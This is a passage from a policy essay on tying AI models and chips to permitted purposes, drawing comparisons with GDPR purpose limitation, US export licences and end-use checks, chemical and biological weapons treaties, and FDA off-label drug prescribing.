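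AI developers can borrow from all of these. A penetration tester, like a lender, should have a document showing that a client asked for the work. The comparison has limits, though, because a credit report concerns a known person who has a reason to look for misuse, while the future victim of a cyberattack usually doesn't know that somebody has asked an AI model for help.

### Binding a trained model to a purpose

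The regimes described so far mainly govern records about people. Training AI on those records creates a model that people can copy, sell and reuse. In articles published in 2024 and 2025, the philosopher Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Ruschemeier argued that purpose limitation should apply to the model as well.

In an example from Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, medical researchers build a model that detects depression from speech, using data that psychiatric patients volunteered to improve diagnosis. A company that makes software for evaluating job interviews then acquires the model. Its customers could now reject applicants who sound depressed, so the patients' data would help employers discriminate against people like them.

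Under the GDPR, the original purpose can stop applying once the recordings have been used to train a model. The GDPR applies when the researchers process identifiable recordings, but not to the trained model if nobody can identify a patient from its numerical parameters. It applies again when an employer analyses an applicant's voice, but now the purpose is hiring and the person it protects is the applicant. Nothing connects this use to the promise made to the patients. The applicant could refuse consent in theory, but Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier point out that people often agree because refusing would end their application.

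They propose two rules to close this gap. First, people may train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes its training data was collected for. Second, anyone who trains a model on a dataset must be able to prove what those purposes were and keep to them, even if the dataset is anonymous. They illustrate the need for the second rule with UK Biobank, a large British health research collection, which shared anonymised data with insurance companies. They would also make developers register a model with a public authority if it could be reused in a high-risk way, whatever its original purpose.

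Under the first rule, the hospital could not sell the depression detector to the interview company, and the company could not avoid the rule by building the detector into a larger system. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier see no equivalent limit in the EU AI Act, which they think does not treat model reuse as a risk factor.

There is a strong case for keeping promises made to the volunteers. Patients who learn that their recordings helped an insurer may refuse to join the next study, which would harm other patients. Regulating the model itself also has a practical advantage, because stopping one sale is easier than investigating thousands of job interviews.

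The proposal protects job applicants less well, because their safety depends on a promise made to the patients. If the hospital's consent form had said "psychiatric research and employment screening", and enough patients had signed it, the first rule would allow the sale, even though the applicants would be no better off. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier rightly stress that a reused model can harm people who never contributed data, but a direct ban on inferring applicants' mental illnesses would protect those people more reliably.

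The first rule could also block useful work. A charity might want to use the detector to help its telephone volunteers recognise callers who need urgent support. Whether this counts as improving psychiatric treatment is debatable, and the patients may be impossible to contact. The proposal exists in slightly different versions, and in the project's summary, the second rule requires only that the two purposes be compatible. That version could allow the charity's use, but it would also bring back the vague test that Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier criticise in the GDPR.

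### General-purpose models

The depression detector is a convenient example because it has one source of data and one obvious purpose. Large language models learn from billions of pages that people wrote for countless reasons. Let P₁ be the set of purposes attached to the first source of training data, P₂ the set attached to the second, and so on. Under a strict reading of the first rule, the model may serve only the purposes common to all n sources:

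P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ.

If one clinic collected recordings for diagnosis and treatment research, and another for treatment research and teaching, a model trained on both could serve only treatment research. If the training data also included a newspaper archive, a recipe website and a motorcycle forum, the sources would have no purpose in common, and the rule would forbid the model entirely, including its harmless uses.

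A developer might avoid an empty set of permitted uses by stating its purpose as "building a general-purpose AI model", but that purpose would permit almost anything the model can do, including judging job interviews. So the first rule either forbids a general-purpose model or barely restrains it, depending on whose purpose counts and how broadly they may state it.

Existing law starts from the developer's purpose. A company that collects personal data from the web is a controller in its own right and must state its own purpose. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft published for consultation in July, confirms that purpose limitation applies to such companies. It also recommends setting precise collection criteria and filtering out some kinds of data. These measures affect what goes into the model much more than what people later do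 with it.

General-purpose models also weaken the reason for controlling the specialised detector. An employer could give an interview transcript to a general model and ask whether the applicant seems depressed. The model might be less accurate than the clinical detector, but it would need no psychiatric recordings and its answer could be just as damaging to the applicant. A rule about use would cover both models, while a rule about the origin of training data would cover only the detector.

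Purpose limitation could still work for specialised versions of general models. A hospital that trains a general model further on its patients' recordings could accept a limit on how that version is used, without restricting the original. The limit would then apply where the link between the model and the patients is clearest. Other controls, such as usage policies and laws against discrimination, would govern the general model.

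### The conflict with large-scale data analysis

Some scholars think purpose limitation was already unworkable before language models became popular. Zarsky (2017) argued in *Incompatible* that the GDPR conflicts with "big data", the search for patterns in very large datasets. Analysts often don't know what they will find until they look, and neither do the people whose data they use. Yet the law requires a controller to specify its purpose before collecting the data.

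Such a controller can describe its purpose so broadly that the description is probably unlawful, ask everyone again whenever it has a new idea, or abandon the idea. Asking again can be expensive. At $5 for each of 100,000 former patients, asking about one new idea would cost $500,000 before any analysis begins. The patients who reply may also differ from those who don't.

The privilege for research and statistics answers part of this objection. A university that finds an unexpected link between two illnesses in old records does not need a new compatibility test to study it. The privilege helps much less if a company wants to act on its findings about individual customers, which is often the profitable use.

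Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier acknowledge that most of the literature sees a conflict between purpose limitation and the promise of unexpected findings. They reply that their proposal regulates the trained model and where people use it, so it supports data-driven research by guarding against abuse of the results. This is persuasive for discoveries within a field such as medicine, where researchers looking for depression might find early signs of Parkinson's disease in the same recordings. It is less persuasive if the recordings turn out to reveal when lorry drivers are tired. The first rule also covers both training and later use, so it does restrict which patterns researchers may look for.

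Large-scale data analysis has continued under the GDPR. The EDPB notes in its guidelines that private companies often rely on legitimate interests when they scrape the web to train generative AI. Either Zarsky overestimated the conflict between big data and purpose limitation, or regulators have not enforced the principle strictly enough to constrain companies. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, who describe serious failures of enforcement, favour the second explanation. If they are right, the survival of big data shows little about whether companies could operate under strictly enforced purpose limitation.

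### The digital omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments to EU digital laws, known as the digital omnibus. As of December 2026, the package has not changed purpose limitation, because the part that amends the GDPR is still a proposal. The part that amends the AI Act has been in force since July. The governments of the member states agreed their negotiating position on the GDPR amendments in the Council of the EU on 21 October. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the European Parliament should settle its position in February 2027, after which negotiations can begin.

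The Council's position would add an article on AI, numbered 88bis, to the GDPR. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that it would confirm that companies may process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without asking for consent. Many already do so, but lawyers have disputed whether the law allows it. *AI* (2026), by the campaign group noyb, calls the change "digital expropriation" and argues that companies could use almost all the data they have collected over past decades.

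That reading probably goes too far. Cornelißen expects that companies will still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. The GDPR also requires more than a legal ground. The Council of the EU's June draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would have kept the GDPR's other principles, including purpose limitation, in force for AI. A company that collected private messages to deliver them would still have to explain why training a model on them was compatible with that purpose. But noyb has reason to worry about how strictly anyone would check the explanation.

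Another amendment might matter more. Under the Council's position, data with names replaced by codes would not count as personal data for a recipient that cannot identify the people behind it. According to Cornelißen, the data would become personal again if the recipient passed it to someone who could identify them. Until then, the recipient could use the data without being bound by the original purpose. This would widen the gap that Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier describe, because a company could train a model on coded patient records that had not been fully anonymised.

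The negotiators also have to define scientific research. The Commission's definition would include work that supports innovation and has commercial aims. Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, reports that Parliament is divided over the definition. Some members want to confirm that developing, training and testing AI can qualify as research, while others want to exclude these activities. One of the two members leading the work favours a broad definition based on international standards for research and development, and the other would confine research to autonomous work in the public interest. Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, published in late November, argues for a definition based on the nature and methods of the work rather than its expected contribution to innovation.

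The June draft would have explicitly exempted research from the five-factor compatibility test. If the final law includes a similar exemption and counts AI training as research, a developer could reuse personal data for training without showing any link to the purpose for which it was first collected. The developer would still need a legal ground and the safeguards in Article 89.

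## How do export licences and weapons treaties tie an item to its use?

Export controls tie goods to a declared use, much as data protection law ties personal data to a stated purpose. The main difference is that a government can send someone to inspect the goods. Weapons treaties go further by making purpose part of the definition of a weapon. Both kinds of rule are decades old. Governments now apply export controls to AI chips and, less consistently, to AI models.

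### One licence, from application to delivery

Suppose an American manufacturer wants to sell a 2,000-litre glass-lined reaction vessel to a textile dye works in Kenya. Glass resists corrosive chemicals, so the vessel is useful for making both dyes and mustard gas.

The manufacturer first consults the Commerce Control List. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which regulates dual-use exports for the US Commerce Department, describes items on this list by their technical features. The list includes corrosion-resistant vessels that hold between 100 and 20,000 litres, so the manufacturer needs a licence to export this one to Kenya.

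The application names the buyer, any intermediaries, the final recipient and the intended use. For many licences, the exporter must also obtain a signed statement in which the buyer and the final recipient describe their business, explain what they will do with the item and promise not to pass it on in breach of US law. This attestation gives the government evidence against the dye works if the vessel turns up elsewhere.

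The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then consults other departments, such as Defense and State. It can refuse the licence, grant it, or grant it with conditions, such as a ban on moving the vessel to another site. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in calendar 2025, taking an average of 62 days each, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*.

The manufacturer has to stay alert even with a licence. Under US rules, exporters "know" a fact if they are aware that it is highly probable, and deliberately avoiding the facts counts as evidence of that awareness. BIS publishes a list of warning signs, or "red flags", such as a small bakery ordering sophisticated lasers. If the dye works declined routine help with installation, or gave a freight company's warehouse as the final address, the manufacturer should find out why before shipping anything.

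After delivery, an American official may visit the dye works to see whether the vessel is there and what it is being used for. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), a check is rated favourable if the recipient is complying fully with the licence, and unfavourable if there are signs of unauthorised use or diversion to someone else. It is rated unverified if the official can't complete it, perhaps because the company won't cooperate or nobody can find its premises.

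### Forbidden uses of unlisted goods

A 50-litre vessel is too small for the list, so the manufacturer can normally ship it to Kenya without a licence. But the manufacturer needs a licence if it knows that the buyer intends to make mustard gas. Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations requires a licence for almost any item, listed or not, if the exporter knows that it is for a forbidden use. These uses include nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, certain missiles and, for some countries, military and military-intelligence purposes.

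Part 744 also restricts exports to particular organisations, most of them on a register called the Entity List. In 2025 the chip-design company Cadence agreed to pay BIS $95 million for exporting software and hardware to listed parties in China.

The end-use provisions in Part 744 are harm-based prohibitions, with a licence requirement in place of an outright ban. With them, BIS doesn't have to predict every pump, valve or program that a weapons maker might want. Their weakness is the knowledge test, which lets an honest exporter fooled by the dye works ship the small vessel without a licence. The large vessel is on the control list, so it needs a licence whatever the exporter believes. The list covers the items for which an exporter's ignorance would be most dangerous, and Part 744 covers the rest.

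### What the checks find

In the 2025 fiscal year, BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries. It carried out 54 of them before deciding on a licence, roughly one for every 560 applications in a year, and the rest after shipment. Officials deciding on a licence therefore rely almost entirely on documents and intelligence reports.

The annual report doesn't give the results of the checks, but the Inspector General's audit gives them for 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus. Most of these checks concerned the risk that buyers in other countries would pass goods on.

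| Fiscal year | Favourable | Unfavourable | Unverified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 143 | 2 | 29 | 174 |
| 2023 | 401 | 36 | 65 | 502 |
| Both years | 544 (80%) | 38 (6%) | 94 (14%) | 676 |

The unverified checks may matter more than the unfavourable ones. In one case, the company supposed to have received the goods in Hong Kong did not answer the request for a check and had no premises there. An official recommended adding it to a public list of unverified companies, but BIS never nominated it.

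These percentages are a poor guide to how often buyers break their promises. BIS staff choose shipments that look risky, which should raise the failure rate, but the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that they chose inconsistently. One employee searched transactions up to a year old, while another went back five years. Most did not mention using the official targeting criteria. Checks cover less than 1% of exported items. The State Department's separate programme for weapons exports has very different results. More than a third of the cases it closed in fiscal 2024 were unfavourable, according to *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems* by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The firm's later *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements* puts the 2025 figure at just under a third. The two programmes cover different goods and choose their cases differently,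 so the difference in results does not prove that arms buyers are less honest.

An unfavourable check has little effect unless somebody acts on it. Of the 38 unfavourable checks, 7 produced no investigative lead. BIS never put 15 of the 94 unverified parties on its internal watch list, and it took almost two years to add another. Auditors also found that 111 of the 157 files they examined lacked supporting records in the main database.

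Critics in Congress doubted that buyers would keep their promises. Export Compliance Daily's *Lawyer* (2025) recounts that a House committee reported in 2023 that BIS was approving most transfers of controlled technology to Chinese companies, even though they would probably break their commitments not to share it with China's defence sector. BIS has since become much less willing to rely on such commitments. It says it granted over 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List under President Biden, but only 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025. When a government can't verify a buyer's purpose, it tends to judge the buyer's identity instead. Akin's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* explains that Congress now also requires yearly reports on end-use checks and on licence applications involving listed companies.

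### Chemical weapons and the general purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, starts from the opposite default to Part 744. Article II counts every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon, along with the ingredients for making it, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited" by the treaty. The types and quantities must also be consistent with those purposes. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. It permits:

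- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical and other peaceful purposes
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military purposes that do not use a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare, such as burning rocket fuel
- law enforcement, including riot control

Nitrogen mustard shows why the treaty needs both the purpose and the quantity. Armies developed it as a weapon, and doctors later used it to treat cancers of the lymphatic system. A hospital may keep enough to treat its patients, but a stock of several tonnes would count as a chemical weapon because the stated medical purpose would not explain that quantity. Inspectors can't observe what a hospital intends to do with its stock, but they can check how much it holds.

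The criterion also covers chemicals that the treaty's drafters had never heard of, including any that are invented in future. In 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok nerve agent, one of a family of poisons developed in the Soviet Union. The treaty's lists did not name the Novichoks until amendments took effect in 2020, but these poisons already counted as chemical weapons because they were toxic and nobody intended them for a permitted purpose. The criterion applies equally to familiar substances such as chlorine, which is legal for purifying water but is a chemical weapon when somebody drops it on a town.

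A permitted-purpose rule this broad rarely obstructs industry, because "other peaceful purposes" allows uses nobody foresaw. The drafters combined a strict default with general permissions, so they did not have to approve each new solvent or medicine.

General permissions can also be ambiguous. In 2002, Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where militants were holding hundreds of hostages, and more than 120 of the hostages died. Governments disagreed for years over whether the Chemical Weapons Convention's permission for "law enforcement" covered such chemicals. In 2021, the treaty's members decided, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions, that it did not cover spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system.

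### Declarations and inspections

The treaty's lists, or schedules, set out what governments must report to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which employs the inspectors. The schedules do not define chemical weapons.

The Kenyan dye works might use thiodiglycol, a solvent for textile dyes that is also an ingredient of mustard gas. Kenya must declare the site if it uses more than one tonne a year, and OPCW inspectors may visit routinely if it uses more than ten. The inspectors can test the factory's claim about its purpose against its stocks, invoices and equipment. If its purchase records show 40 tonnes but its dye sales account for only 12, they can ask what happened to the other 28.

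Sites below the thresholds get much less attention. A laboratory may make up to 100 grams a year of even the most dangerous scheduled chemicals for medical or other research without declaring it, an amount that could kill many people. The treaty lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

In 2023, inspectors finished verifying the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. But they had not prevented the use of chlorine in Syria, which joined the treaty in 2013. OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force dropped chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. The general purpose criterion made the attack illegal, but chlorine is too common for inspectors to track every cylinder.

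### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, similarly prohibits germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. It has no inspectorate. Negotiators spent years on a system of declarations and visits, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. In practice, members exchange information voluntarily, and they can complain to the UN Security Council.

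The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. The treaty's purpose criterion clearly prohibited the work, but outsiders had no right to enter the site and check.

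Inspections for biological weapons would also be harder than for chemical weapons. A vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use the same fermenters. Because bacteria multiply, a weapons maker may need to keep only a vial, so a small quantity is much weaker evidence of purpose than it is for chemicals. An AI model is more like the bacteria than like a chemical such as thiodiglycol, since one copy is enough to make any number of others.

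### Licences for advanced chips

AI chips are much easier to count, and as of December 2026 the US government controls AI exports mainly through them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January, covers Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. BIS used to presume it would refuse licences to send these chips to China, but it now judges each application individually if the exporter makes a series of certifications.

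Some certifications concern supply. The exporter must show that the sale won't delay orders from American customers, and that the total computing power sent to China in a given chip is at most half of what American customers have received. Others resemble the conditions on the reaction vessel:

- The chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons uses.
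- The recipient has procedures for screening customers who will use the chips remotely.
- The exporter lists intended remote customers from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
- A recipient that rents out the chips will not give forbidden parties remote access to algorithms trained on them.
- Neither the recipient nor its rental customers will pass on trained model weights, the numbers that make up a model, to undisclosed users without permission from BIS.

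An independent American laboratory must also test samples from every shipment. The test measures the chips' speed but cannot show how anyone will use them, so BIS depends on the certifications and whatever it can confirm later to determine their use.

The condition on model weights extends control from the chip to the models made with it. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier similarly want purpose limitation to extend from personal data to the models trained on it. Taken literally, the condition would also stop a rental customer from publishing its model for anyone to download, because nobody could list the recipients in advance.

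### Chips that customers use from abroad

Until recently, a Chinese company that couldn't buy restricted chips could rent them in another country. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The chips stayed in a country such as Malaysia, and only the results of the calculations crossed the border.

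The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, largely ends this arrangement for big customers. Under the new section 744.24 of the regulations, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

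Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing speed. An H200 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. CFG argued that controlling every chip as a dual-use item could be an overreaction, since several American universities had 100 to 300 similar H100 chips for research. A cluster of that size is well below the new threshold. The rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a large cluster among several buildings.

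The rule also applies if the use changes. If a data centre buys 2,000 chips to serve local banks and two years later rents them to a Chinese AI developer, it then needs a licence, even if it was not a party to the original export. Data centres that were already providing such services have until 17 February 2027 to get one. A controller under the GDPR can usually decide for itself whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one, but the data centre has to ask BIS.

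This control mostly depends on who the customer is and how much computing power they get, although BIS describes it as an end-use control. A Chinese hospital group training a model to read X-rays would need the same licence as a weapons laboratory, though BIS could treat their applications differently. The only exception based on purpose is for commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products. The same chips can train a language model, so a data centre relying on this exception needs some way to tell what its customer is running.

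### Diversion

Smugglers have given the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) good reason to doubt what buyers tell it. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of the company's servers to China through front companies in South-East Asia. BIS calls this the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. The defendants have not been convicted.

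The total may be far larger. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip and its supporting equipment use 1.5 kilowatts, that is about a million chips. Some lawmakers suspect officials have been slow to act. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats are seeking records of how the government handled an investigation into the Singapore company Megaspeed. The investigation has not led to any published finding of wrongdoing.

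BIS responded in November by requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. The licence requirement makes diversion harder without requiring anyone to prove what a particular buyer intends, but an honest Brazilian university now has to apply for a licence because of what other buyers might do.

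Even a perfect record of where the chips are would not show how people use them. CFG would prefer chips that report their location and use and can be switched off remotely. Chips lacked these features when CFG wrote its briefing, and adding them would have taken substantial time and money.

### Models as exports

The US government has tried controlling models directly. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* introduced a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. BIS never enforced the framework, and the November rule formally removed the control. Unpublished weights probably still fall under Part 744 if an exporter knows that the recipient wants them for a weapons programme.

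On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that developers have already published as open source or in papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

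Under the Chinese draft, a developer in Hangzhou might need a licence to install a restricted model on a customer's servers in Jakarta, but not to answer the same customer's questions from servers in Hangzhou. The customer could get identical answers either way. The distinction makes sense if China mainly wants to stop foreigners from acquiring the technology, but much less sense for preventing misuse, which the ministry gives as one of its aims.

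US law makes a similar distinction for software. According to the Wiley alert, BIS has historically held that letting foreigners use a program on an American server is not an export, provided they can't download it and don't receive its code or other controlled technology. The November rule narrows this reasoning for computing power, but an American company can still offer a model to users abroad without an export licence in most cases. Other laws, however, restrict Americans' support for weapons programmes.

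### End-use conditions for copied and remote models

An end-use condition is only as good as the evidence that somebody can gather afterwards, and that evidence depends on what the customer receives.

| What the customer receives | What a later check can establish | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction vessel | Whether it is still at the dye works, and what is in it | Penalties, and no further equipment |
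| AI chips | Whether they are in the data centre, and who rents them if the records are honest | Penalties, and no further chips |
| A copy of a model's weights | Whether the customer has a copy, but not whether anyone else does | Penalties, but other copies keep working |
| Remote access to a model | What each account asked and what the model answered, if the developer keeps records | The developer can close the account |

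If the reaction vessel is diverted, it will be missing from the dye works, but a model can be copied and sent elsewhere while the original stays in place. An inspector could visit the licensed customer every month, find the weights on the right server and give a favourable rating each time, while a copy ran in another country. A condition against passing on the weights still has some value, since it gives an honest company a duty to secure them and prosecutors something to enforce, but it can't have the same practical effect as a condition on a vessel.

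A developer that posts a model's weights for anyone to download has no list of recipients and no end-user statements. Export regimes also commonly exclude published software, as CFG notes of the EU's dual-use regulation and the Wassenaar Arrangement. A government could still restrict the chips needed to run a large model at scale, but a small model may run on a laptop.

Remote access is the easiest of these arrangements to tie to a purpose, though both the Chinese draft and US practice largely leave it outside export control. The developer keeps the weights and can examine use as it happens, instead of relying on an official's visit months later to less than 1% of recipients. It can also compare a customer's activity with the purpose the customer declared, which is roughly like comparing the dye works' purchases with its sales. Such monitoring does little to prevent harm from requests like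 the virus experiment, where the first answer may be enough to cause it.

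## What does medicine show about approving uses one by one?

Export officials usually judge a buyer's purpose from documents, before anyone uses the item. In medicine, a doctor who has met the patient makes much of that judgement. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves each medicine for particular uses. The manufacturer may advertise it only for those uses, but a doctor may prescribe it for others.

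An approved use of a drug, called an *indication*, names a condition and a group of patients. Prescribing a drug outside its indications is *off-label use*. Because off-label use is legal and common, researchers can compare results for patients when doctors follow a list of permitted purposes and when they depart from it, which is possible in few other regimes.

### How a use gets onto the label

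The FDA approves a medicine for a specific use because whether its risks are acceptable depends on what it treats. A drug that damages the nerves may be worth taking for leukaemia but not for a headache. The manufacturer therefore proposes a use and collects evidence for it. After laboratory and animal tests, it usually gives the drug to a few dozen people to look for dangerous effects, then to a few hundred patients to find a suitable dose. Finally, it compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients.

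Since 1962, US law has required "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug works for its proposed use. The FDA traditionally expected two convincing trials, but since 1997 the law has expressly let it accept one trial with supporting evidence. FDA staff examine the data, weigh the benefits against the risks and agree on the label's wording with the manufacturer.

To add an approved use to a drug's label, the manufacturer submits another application with evidence for that use. The FDA aims to decide within ten months, or six for urgent cases, but the trials take much longer. In 1998, the FDA approved thalidomide, which had caused severe birth defects around 1960, for a complication of leprosy. Researchers reported in 1999 that it also helped some patients with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, and the FDA approved it for myeloma in 2006. If doctors could have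 prescribed it only for the uses on its label, most myeloma patients would have had to wait seven years.

Some common uses of drugs are never approved. The FDA approved trazodone for depression in 1981, but doctors often prescribe it for insomnia and anxiety. Kadiyala, Chenoweth and Watanabe (2025), in *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending*, estimate that Americans filled about 24 million trazodone prescriptions in 2019, at least 85% of them off-label. Total spending was $294 million, or about $12 a prescription. No company has much reason to find out whether the most popular uses deserve approval. Several companies sell the drug, so if one paid for a large insomnia trial, pharmacists could still dispense its competitors' identical pills.

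### Who has to follow the label

A manufacturer that promotes an unapproved use can face prosecution. In 2004, Warner-Lambert pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $430 million over its promotion of gabapentin, an epilepsy drug, for uses the FDA had not approved. This ban pressures companies to run trials, because they can't advertise a use without them.

Doctors answer to patients, who can sue for negligence, to state boards, which can withdraw their licences, and to insurers, which can refuse to pay. Insurers often consult reference works that rate the evidence for off-label uses. These works act as a second list alongside the approved uses, and their editors can revise it without waiting for a manufacturer to apply.

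The freedom to prescribe drugs for unapproved uses lets doctors discover new uses while they watch how their patients respond. But as *Patient-reported Outcomes as a Source of Evidence in Off-Label Prescribing* points out, one doctor may see too few cases to tell a real effect from a placebo effect or natural recovery.

The FDA can also guard against a particular danger without restricting what a drug is used for. When it approved thalidomide, which can cause birth defects, it required doctors, pharmacists and patients to register, and women who could become pregnant to use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests. Doctors could decide what to prescribe the drug for, but these conditions applied to myeloma patients as well as leprosy patients.

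Some countries supervise off-label use more closely. *Outcomes of off-label drug uses in hospitals* describes five public hospitals in Catalonia where doctors had to apply for permission to use drugs off-label in 2011 and 2012. The hospital's medical director had to authorise the treatment, and the patient had to consent.

### How much prescribing is off-label?

The standard American estimate of off-label prescribing comes from Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006), in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*. They used a nationally representative 2001 survey of which drugs doctors used for which diagnoses. For 160 common drugs, they classified each pairing of drug and diagnosis as approved, off-label with strong scientific support, or off-label with little or no support.

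About 21% of medication use was off-label, and 73% of that, or about 15% of all use, had little or no scientific support. The off-label share was 83% for gabapentin, which suggests that an unapproved use can spread widely once doctors hear about it.

Off-label prescribing is more common where trials are scarce. *Influence of data disclosures on physician decisions about off-label uses* cites estimates that 50% to 75% of cancer treatments are off-label, and that 62% of children's outpatient visits lead to an off-label prescription. Manufacturers have often avoided testing drugs on children, so a doctor who kept strictly to the labels would have little to offer many young patients.

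Doctors don't always know when they are prescribing a drug for a use the FDA hasn't approved. American Medical News (2009) reported on a national survey in which doctors correctly identified whether the FDA had approved a drug for a given condition about half the time, which is no better than guessing.

### Are unlisted uses more dangerous?

Radley and colleagues did not assess patient safety, but Eguale and colleagues (2016) did in *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events*. They studied 46,021 patients of primary care clinics in Quebec, who received 151,305 new prescriptions between 2005 and 2009. The study was possible because the doctors had to record the reason for every new prescription, which, as The Hospitalist's *An arena of the unknown* explains, American doctors generally don't do. The Quebec doctors also recorded why they stopped or changed a drug and whether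 it had harmed the patient.

HMP Global Learning Network reports that about 11.8% of the prescriptions were off-label, and 80.9% of those lacked strong evidence. The researchers compared the rates of adverse events in each group, after adjusting for differences between patients. A ratio of 1.5 means that events occurred at 1.5 times the rate for approved uses.

| Type of use | Adverse events compared with approved use | 95% confidence interval |
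|---|---|---|
| All off-label use | 1.44 | 1.30 to 1.60 |
| Off-label without strong evidence | 1.54 | 1.37 to 1.72 |
| Off-label with strong evidence | 1.10 | 0.88 to 1.38 |

The extra risk was therefore concentrated in the uses without good evidence. Approval seems to predict safety mainly because the FDA requires evidence before it approves a use. Most of the difference in risk disappears when an unapproved use has good evidence.

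The results don't prove that well-supported off-label uses are exactly as safe as approved ones. Only about 3,400 prescriptions fell into that group, and the confidence interval includes a rate up to 38% higher. Doctors may also try unproven uses when the approved treatments have failed, so some of those patients were probably sicker to begin with. Counting adverse events also doesn't measure whether a drug works.

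A ban on off-label prescribing would have stopped 17,847 of these prescriptions, including the 3,400 with strong evidence. A rule based on evidence would have allowed those 3,400 and subjected the other 14,400 to review. The list of approved uses would still have been a useful first screen, since four out of five unlisted uses lacked strong evidence. But even those uses caused only about one adverse event in every 460 months of treatment, compared with one in 800 for approved uses, and that risk is worth taking for some patients with no good alternative.

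Other factors also predicted harm much better than purpose did. The ratio was 3.23 for patients taking five to seven drugs and 6.33 for anti-infective drugs, both much larger than the ratio for off-label use. A regulator who checked only whether a use was listed would have missed these risks.

China has since written an evidence test into law. Its Physician Law, which took effect in March 2022, allows off-label use in special circumstances, such as when no better treatment exists, if medical evidence supports it and the patient consents. *Off-label drug use in China after the Physician Law (2021)* reviews a study of one maternity hospital's obstetrics department, which compared the first half of 2021 with the first half of 2022. Off-label use without sufficient evidence fell from 8.29% to 2.51% among outpatients and from 30.00% to 9.03% among inpatients. The falls are large, but the study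 covers one department with no comparison group, and the law was in force for only part of the second period.

An AI developer could similarly respond to an unlisted purpose by asking for more evidence rather than refusing. A researcher with an unusual project might supply a protocol or an ethics approval. This only works if someone at the developer can judge the documents and the benefit of the work justifies the time spent on them.

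### Controlled drugs and what the doctor knew

The problems with off-label prescribing are mostly honest mistakes. Opioid painkillers such as oxycodone present a different problem, because some people want to sell them or feed an addiction. Under the Controlled Substances Act, an opioid prescription is lawful only if a doctor issues it for a "legitimate medical purpose" and in the usual course of professional practice.

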